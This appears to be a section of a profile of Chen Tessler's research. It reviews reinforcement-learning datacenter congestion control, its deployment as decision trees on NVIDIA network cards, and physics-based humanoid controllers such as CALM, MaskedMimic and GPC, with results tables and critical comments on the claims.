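The agent trained in a simulator on three cases at once, with two, four and eight senders and a single receiver. Training took two to three hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The group then tested the agent with up to 8,192 flows (64 simulated servers with 128 flows each). They compared it with three hand-written algorithms: DCQCN, which reacts to warning marks from switches; Swift, which reacts to delay; and HPCC, which needs detailed measurements from the switches. Each cell of the table gives link utilization in percent, the slowest flow's rate as a percentage of the fastest flow's, and the queue delay in microseconds.

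| Flows | ADPG | DCQCN | Swift | HPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 92 / 95 / 8 | 100 / 56 / 11 | 97 / 94 / 26 | 83 / 96 / 5 |
| 1,024 | 90 / 70 / 15 | 100 / 50 / 13 | 89 / 96 / 27 | 59 / 48 / 27 |
| 4,096 | 91 / 44 / 26 | 95 / 65 / 12 | 88 / 85 / 77 | packet loss |
| 8,192 | 92 / 29 / 42 | 95 / 64 / 12 | packet loss | packet loss |

ADPG was trained with no more than eight flows but kept thousands under control, which no other learned method managed. PPO, for example, used 1% of the link with 128 flows and had long periods of packet loss with 1,024 or more. However, DCQCN was ahead of ADPG on all three measures at 4,096 and 8,192 flows. The group counted differences of up to five points as similar, so the two were about equal in link use, but DCQCN was clearly better in fairness and delay. Tessler and colleagues wrote that rivals "marginally outperformed" their method in certain tasks,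 which understates the gap in fairness, where ADPG scored 29 and DCQCN 64. In theory, ADPG's reward leads to equal shares for all flows, but the shares became less equal as the number of flows grew.

ADPG's advantage was that it never failed outright. In a test where short bursts interrupted one long flow, DCQCN didn't recover within a reasonable time, while ADPG returned to full speed faster than Swift. When every server sent to every other, ADPG used slightly more of the link's capacity than any other algorithm, though Swift shared it more evenly.

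The group also ran the agent on real network cards, where each decision took about 400 microseconds. The hand-written rules took about one microsecond, and the group had assumed a similar speed for ADPG in simulation. With 2,000 flows, the agent used 72% of the link, the same as HPCC, while DCQCN used 78% and Swift 83%. With two flows, it was within three percentage points of the best.

### Decision trees in the network card

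Round trips in these networks take around 10 microseconds, so a controller that needs 400 microseconds reacts far too late. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with Tessler as third author, set a limit of about two microseconds per decision. The network card's processors had only hundreds of bytes of memory for the program and couldn't handle decimal fractions directly. The original network had 2,753 weights and a memory component that tracked each flow's history.

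The group first shrank the network and converted it to whole-number arithmetic, but it still took 450 microseconds to run. Replacing the memory component with a short window of recent measurements reduced this to 17. They then used distillation, as in the Minecraft work, but with decision trees as the student. A decision tree is a chain of if-else questions, which a simple processor can answer quickly. They built the trees with gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Up to ten trees, each at most four questions deep, reproduced the network's choices in 0.9 microseconds. The group reports a 500-fold speed-up, which is relative to the 450-microsecond network. The trees were about 19 times faster than the 17-microsecond version.

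In simulation, where both had the same reaction time, the trees performed as well as the small network. On real cards with 64 flows, the network delivered 31% of the link's capacity and lost about 60,000 packets per flow, while the trees delivered 86% and lost fewer than two. With 16 flows, the network was slightly better, at 91% against 86%.

Fuhrer and colleagues changed the reward so that flows would ignore small delays, and ran the trees on a cluster of 64 servers. With many senders and one receiver, DCQCN still delivered slightly more data, but the learned policy had much shorter delays. At 4,096 flows, the learned policy lost 2.8 packets per flow, compared with 25.7 for DCQCN and 9.1 for Swift. When all servers sent to one another, it delivered more data than DCQCN with less delay. It also recovered fastest from short bursts. It did worse on very small messages of 32 bytes, where it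 slowed down unnecessarily. The comparison is limited because the group had to write its own version of Swift and couldn't test HPCC, as the switches didn't supply the necessary measurements.

The group also tested the policy on artificial situations to find out what it had learned. The policy cuts the rate by 11% when congestion first appears, but by only 6% if the congestion continues. It raises the rate by 15% when a congested link suddenly has room, but by only 5% if the link was already underused. These large initial changes and smaller later ones help explain how the policy can react quickly without constant swings.

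Tessler and colleagues had written that their algorithm was "being productized" for some of the world's largest datacenters. Fuhrer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no learned congestion control was yet in production, and presented their tests as evidence that it was feasible.

Their paper lists Tessler only under NVIDIA Research, while the internship paper also listed him at the Technion. He completed his doctorate the same year with a thesis that the Technion lists as "Structure and Priors in Reinforcement Learning". In RL, a prior is knowledge the designer builds in before training, such as the reward formula that replaced a critic in the congestion work.

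## Simulated humanoids at NVIDIA, 2023–2026

Tessler is now a research scientist at NVIDIA. His staff page there gives no start date, but the affiliations on his papers suggest that he joined around the end of his doctorate in 2022.

Tessler's main collaborators on simulated characters have been Gal Chechik, of NVIDIA's Israeli lab and Bar-Ilan University, and Xue Bin Peng, of Simon Fraser University and NVIDIA in Canada. Chechik had already worked with him on datacenter networks. Peng led two earlier projects that Tessler built on: DeepMimic (2018), which trains a policy to copy one recorded movement, and ASE (2022), which trains a single policy on many movements.

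### Balance and imitation

In physics-based animation, a simulator computes a character's movement from the forces at its joints and from gravity, friction and contact. Ordinary computer animation sets the pose directly, which can leave a foot floating or halfway through the floor. The humanoid in Tessler's 2024 work has 69 joint angles. Thirty times a second, the policy sets a target for each angle, and a controller at the joint pulls towards the target like a damped spring. The policy can move the body forward only by pushing against the ground, and a badly placed foot may cause a fall several steps later.

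The reward is difficult to design too. In MuJoCo's Humanoid task, a policy can earn the rewards for speed and staying upright while moving in a way that no person would. Motion capture, which records the movements of real people, allows a much more detailed reward. At every step, the training program compares the simulated body with the recording and rewards the policy for matching the positions, angles and speeds of the joints. The recordings don't include the forces that produced the movements, so the policy still has to find those by trial and error. DeepMimic trained policies this way, but each could perform only the recording it had learned.

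### CALM: a code for each movement

In *CALM* (Conditional Adversarial Latent Models), Tessler, Kasten and colleagues, including Mannor, (2023) trained one policy for a character with a sword and shield, using 160 motion recordings that total a little over half an hour. The method trains three networks together. They presented the work at SIGGRAPH, the leading computer graphics conference.

The encoder turns two seconds of recorded movement into a latent code, a list of 64 numbers that represents that kind of movement. The group scaled every code to length one, so the codes lie on the surface of a sphere. Training moves the codes of overlapping clips closer together and those of randomly chosen clips farther apart.

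The policy receives the state of the body and a latent code z, and chooses the joint targets. To improve, it needs a measure of how well its movement fits the code, and this comes from the discriminator. The discriminator receives two consecutive states, s and s′, along with the code, and estimates the probability D that they come from the matching recording and not from the simulation. The policy's reward is

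r = −log(1 − D(s, s′ | z))

The reward is about 0.1 when D is 0.1 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. The discriminator also learns to reject real movements paired with random codes, so a character that walks perfectly when the code stands for a kick gets little reward.

The policy can produce variations and transitions that nobody recorded, because it doesn't have to match a recording frame by frame. The group switched codes at random moments during training so the policy would learn transitions. Training took five billion steps, or about five years of movement at 30 decisions per second, spread over 4,096 simulations on one graphics card.

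ASE also used latent codes, but its encoder matched recordings to codes imprecisely, so a user couldn't reliably ask for a particular movement. The group showed human raters 40 reference movements with three attempts at each. The raters accepted 78% of CALM's attempts and 35% of ASE's. CALM's movements were also slightly more varied, with a diversity score of 19.8 against ASE's 18.6.

The code for "run" doesn't determine where to run. For this, the group trained a high-level policy that picks a new code six times a second, an arrangement similar to the controller and skills in the Minecraft work. Its reward is

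exp(−0.25 · ‖d\* − d‖²) + exp(−4 · ‖z − ẑ‖²)

where d\* is the requested direction, d the actual one, z the chosen code and ẑ the code of the requested style. The direction term is forgiving: a character that moves the opposite way still gets 0.37 out of 1. The style term is strict and drops almost to zero for an unrelated code. Tessler and his co-authors admit that balancing the two required "delicate tuning", the kind of work that RCPO was meant to reduce.

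After this training, a user directs the character with a finite-state machine, a short set of rules for when to switch movements. For example, the character can crouch-walk towards a target until it is less than a meter away, then kick, then celebrate. The rules send walking commands through the high-level policy and pass the code for the kick straight to the low-level one. A user can change the order or swap the kick for a sword swipe without retraining. On two tasks, reaching a location and knocking down a target, all combinations of three gaits and three final movements scored between 0.96 and 1.

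This freedom applies only to movements like those in the recordings. When given a code for standing idle, the character sometimes crept along in tiny, unrealistic steps. The group couldn't guarantee good results for unseen movements and expected trouble on stairs and rough ground. Also, the high-level policy controls only the direction of travel, not the path of a sword.

### MaskedMimic: filling in the rest of a movement

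A CALM user has to find a recording of the desired movement, but it is often easier to specify only part of the movement, such as where the head should be in one second. Tessler, Guo and colleagues (2024) presented *MaskedMimic* at SIGGRAPH Asia. It treats control as inpainting, the image-editing term for filling in the missing parts of a picture.

The group first trained a tracker, a policy that receives the full poses for the next moments of a recording and learns by RL to reproduce them. It was rewarded for matching joint positions, rotations and speeds, with a penalty for energy use to reduce jitter. The training world had flat ground, an area of stairs, slopes and gravel, and an area with furniture. On flat ground, an attempt ended as soon as any joint was more than 25 centimeters from its position in the recording. Movements that the tracker often failed to reproduce were sampled more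 frequently in training.

The tracker then served as the teacher for MaskedMimic, a more flexible policy. The training program hides a random part of each recording and gives the student only the rest, which may be every joint in every frame, or just a sentence, a piece of furniture or the position of one hand. The student controls the body, and at each step the teacher, which receives the full recording, supplies the action it would have taken there. Because the student learns from the situations that its own mistakes lead to, small errors are less likely to build up.

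Partial instructions are ambiguous. A character can reach a spot one second away by walking, leaping or crawling, and a network that learns the average of these may do none of them properly. MaskedMimic therefore uses a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts. The prior receives the partial instructions and predicts a range of suitable latent codes. The encoder, which exists only during training, receives the full movement and shifts the prior's prediction towards the right code. The decoder turns the code and the state of the body into an action. Training maximizes

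log-likelihood of the teacher's action − α · KL(encoder ‖ prior)

where KL measures how far apart the two ranges of codes are. The first term makes the code useful for copying the teacher. The second keeps the encoder close to what the prior can predict from partial instructions, so the prior can work alone after training. The group raised α from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, which put accurate copying first.

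If the program hides different joints in every frame, the student can infer them from neighboring frames and never learns to handle a real gap. The group therefore often kept the same joints hidden for many frames and sometimes hid all future poses. Without this approach, the character never sat on a chair successfully, while the full system succeeded in 96.9% of attempts. When the encoder no longer worked as a correction to the prior, success fell to 21.1%. Removing the autoencoder lowered success by only 3.7 points, so modeling ambiguity mattered much less for this task than the choice of gaps.

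### One controller, many tasks

Each task now corresponds to a different set of gaps. For virtual reality, the user's headset and hand controllers supply three positions, and the policy fills in the rest of the body. A joystick command becomes a position and orientation for the pelvis one second ahead. To make the character sit, the user supplies the corners of a box around the chair. The user can also combine inputs, such as a path for the head and the text "a person raises both hands and walks forward".

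The movements came from AMASS, a large motion capture collection. Their text labels came from HumanML3D, and recordings of people sitting on furniture came from SAMP. The table shows how well four methods reproduced full-body movements from the head and hands alone. The error is the average distance of all joints from their recorded positions.

| Method | Success, training movements | Success, new movements | Error, new movements |
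|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedMimic | 98.6% | 98.1% | 58.1 mm |
| PULSE | 99.5% | 93.4% | 88.6 mm |
| ASE | 79.8% | 37.6% | 120.5 mm |
| CALM | 16.6% | 10.1% | 122.4 mm |

PULSE, by Luo and colleagues, was slightly better on movements it had trained on, so MaskedMimic's advantage is in generalizing to new movements. MaskedMimic needed no extra training for this task, while the other three methods each needed a new high-level policy. CALM did poorly partly because its discriminator rewards movement that resembles a recording, not movement that puts each hand in the right place. The group took the figures for the other three methods from Luo and colleagues' paper.

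Given complete poses, the tracker succeeded on 99.8% of new movements. The more flexible MaskedMimic succeeded on 99.2%, the same as PHC+, an earlier tracker that switches between several networks. Guided only by the pelvis, MaskedMimic still succeeded on 98.4%, compared with 93.4% for the hands and 91.8% for the feet. Tessler and his co-authors suggest that a pelvis sensor could noticeably improve virtual-reality systems.

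They also tested MaskedMimic on goals that didn't come from recordings, running 5,000 random trials per task. It followed paths in 96.3% of trials on both flat and rough ground, and followed steering commands in 97.8% on flat ground and 93.8% on rough. The limits were generous, and a path counted as a failure only if the character strayed more than two meters from it. Reaching for a point with the right hand was harder. It succeeded in 88.7% of trials on flat ground, with an average error of 20 centimeters.

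The group calls writing such goals "goal-engineering", by analogy with writing prompts for language models. It replaces reward design but is still manual. To sit down, for instance, the character first walks towards the chair, guided by a direction and the text "the person walks normally". Within two meters of the chair, it receives only the box. Loose goals raised the success rate because they left room to recover balance, but they gave the user less control.

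Some movements jittered, and backflips and breakdancing remained difficult. On rough ground, the character walked much as it would on a flat floor, without choosing good footholds. It could follow short commands such as "kick" but struggled with longer ones such as "a person takes 4 steps and then raises their hands", perhaps because its input includes only about the last second of its past movement.

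### Objects and shared software

MaskedMimic's character could sit on a chair but not pick anything up. *MaskedManipulator* (Tessler, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to handling objects, again by training a tracker and distilling it into a policy that accepts partial goals. A user can specify only where an object should be and when, and the policy generates the body movements to get it there. The paper also demonstrates tracking from the head, hands and object, and behavior with no goal, in which the character does something suited to the object in front of it. Luo, who led PULSE, is a co-author.

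Tessler is first author, with eight coauthors, of ProtoMotions3 (2025), free software for training simulated humanoids. It includes versions of MaskedMimic and ASE. According to NVIDIA's *ProtoMotions Documentation*, it works with five physics simulators and includes Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoid robots. A researcher can therefore try the same method on an animated character and a simulated robot without writing a separate training system for each.

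### GPC: movement as a vocabulary

The largest of these projects, *GPC* (Generative Pretrained Controllers), uses a design based on that of language models. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the controller on Bones, a collection of about 343,000 recordings totaling over 680 hours, compared with 40 hours in AMASS. Tessler is the third of four authors, and the group built its training system on ProtoMotions.

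CALM and MaskedMimic use continuous codes, which can take any value. Between the codes that training has covered there may be gaps, where the decoder produces unnatural movement. GPC allows only a fixed set of values. Its encoder describes the next moments of a recording with 40 numbers and rounds each of them to one of nine levels:

ẑ = round(4 · tanh(z))

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the result is a whole number from −4 to 4. For example, z = 0.3 gives 1. A decoder turns the 40 rounded numbers and the state of the body into joint targets. The group trained both networks by RL to track the recordings. Rounding would normally block the training signal from reaching the encoder, so the training procedure ignores rounding when it computes updates.

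The group then packed the 40 numbers into eight tokens, each with 9⁵ = 59,049 possible values, similar in size to the vocabulary of a language model. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict these tokens one after another from the state of the body. All eight tokens belong to the same instant, and the model has no record of tokens from earlier instants, so one movement leads into the next only through the body's current pose and speed. When the model runs without a task, the humanoid walks, rolls, jumps and dances.

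To teach the character a task, the group freezes the transformer, adds small adjustable layers with less than 1% of its parameters, and trains them by RL with a task reward. At each step, selection is limited to the most likely tokens that together account for 90% of the probability in the frozen model's predictions. This keeps the movement natural even when the reward measures only the distance to a target. With such a reward, the character learned to jump between platforms and crawl under barriers.

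GPC tracked 99.98% of the Bones recordings, but an ordinary network without rounded codes matched that rate with a smaller error (25.6 millimeters against 34.9). The high success rate is therefore not evidence for the vocabulary. The test was also more lenient than MaskedMimic's because it averaged the error over the whole recording, while MaskedMimic's test counted a failure if the average error across the joints exceeded half a meter in any single frame. Training the encoder together with the policy cut the error by more than half compared with training the encoder on recordings alone.

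The group got better evidence by pushing the character. They compared GPC with a model that used continuous codes, in 480 runs of 20 seconds for each kind of push. The table gives the share of runs in which the character was not on the ground at the end.

| Push | GPC | Continuous codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 79.4% |
| Moderate (2.4 m/s) | 68.1% | 44.4% |
| Strong (9.8 m/s) | 52.5% | 3.1% |

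Some of the recordings show people getting up after a fall, and GPC learned to do this from them, without a reward for it. Its feet moved more jerkily than the competing system's, especially after a push, possibly because of its quick corrective steps.

On a task of walking to a target, GPC succeeded in 94.2% of 256 attempts, a model with continuous codes in 93.9%, and MaskedMimic in 89.9%. The first two differ by less than one attempt. MaskedMimic was at a disadvantage because it wasn't trained for the task and its instructions fixed the pelvis at a constant height, which never happens in real movement. Tessler co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent test of his method.

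Shi and colleagues also showed that 20 seconds of recorded crouch-walking could make the character crouch on its way to a target. They write that this "does not compromise task performance", but the average reward fell from 230 to 143. The main limits they name are that GPC mostly covers getting from place to place and that it doesn't yet accept text or handle objects.

### Text, other projects and robots

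Tessler's NVIDIA publication list includes *Kimodo* (2026), which generates human movement, including everyday activities, dancing and combat, from written descriptions. It is designed to prepare animations in batches, not to control a body in real time. The same list includes HIL, a method for imitating athletic movement. Tessler also worked on Task Tokens, which adapts a frozen MaskedMimic to new tasks through a small learned input, and on Gradient Boosting RL, which trains decision trees directly by RL.

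Papers on physics-based characters now commonly cite MaskedMimic. Three examples from 2026 are *SCRIPT*, *NaP-Control* and *MaskAdapt*.

The results for CALM, MaskedMimic and GPC come from simulation. *Unified Whole-Body Control for Physically Simulated Humanoids*, an NVIDIA blog post listed under Tessler's name, presents MaskedMimic as part of Project GR00T, the company's humanoid robot program. The post calls real robots a natural next step, beginning with training on a simulated Unitree H1, and says they would need faster computation and better recovery from failure. GPC has since made progress on recovery, but only in simulation. The *Kimodo* paper demonstrates a use of Kimodo's generated movements in humanoid robotics.
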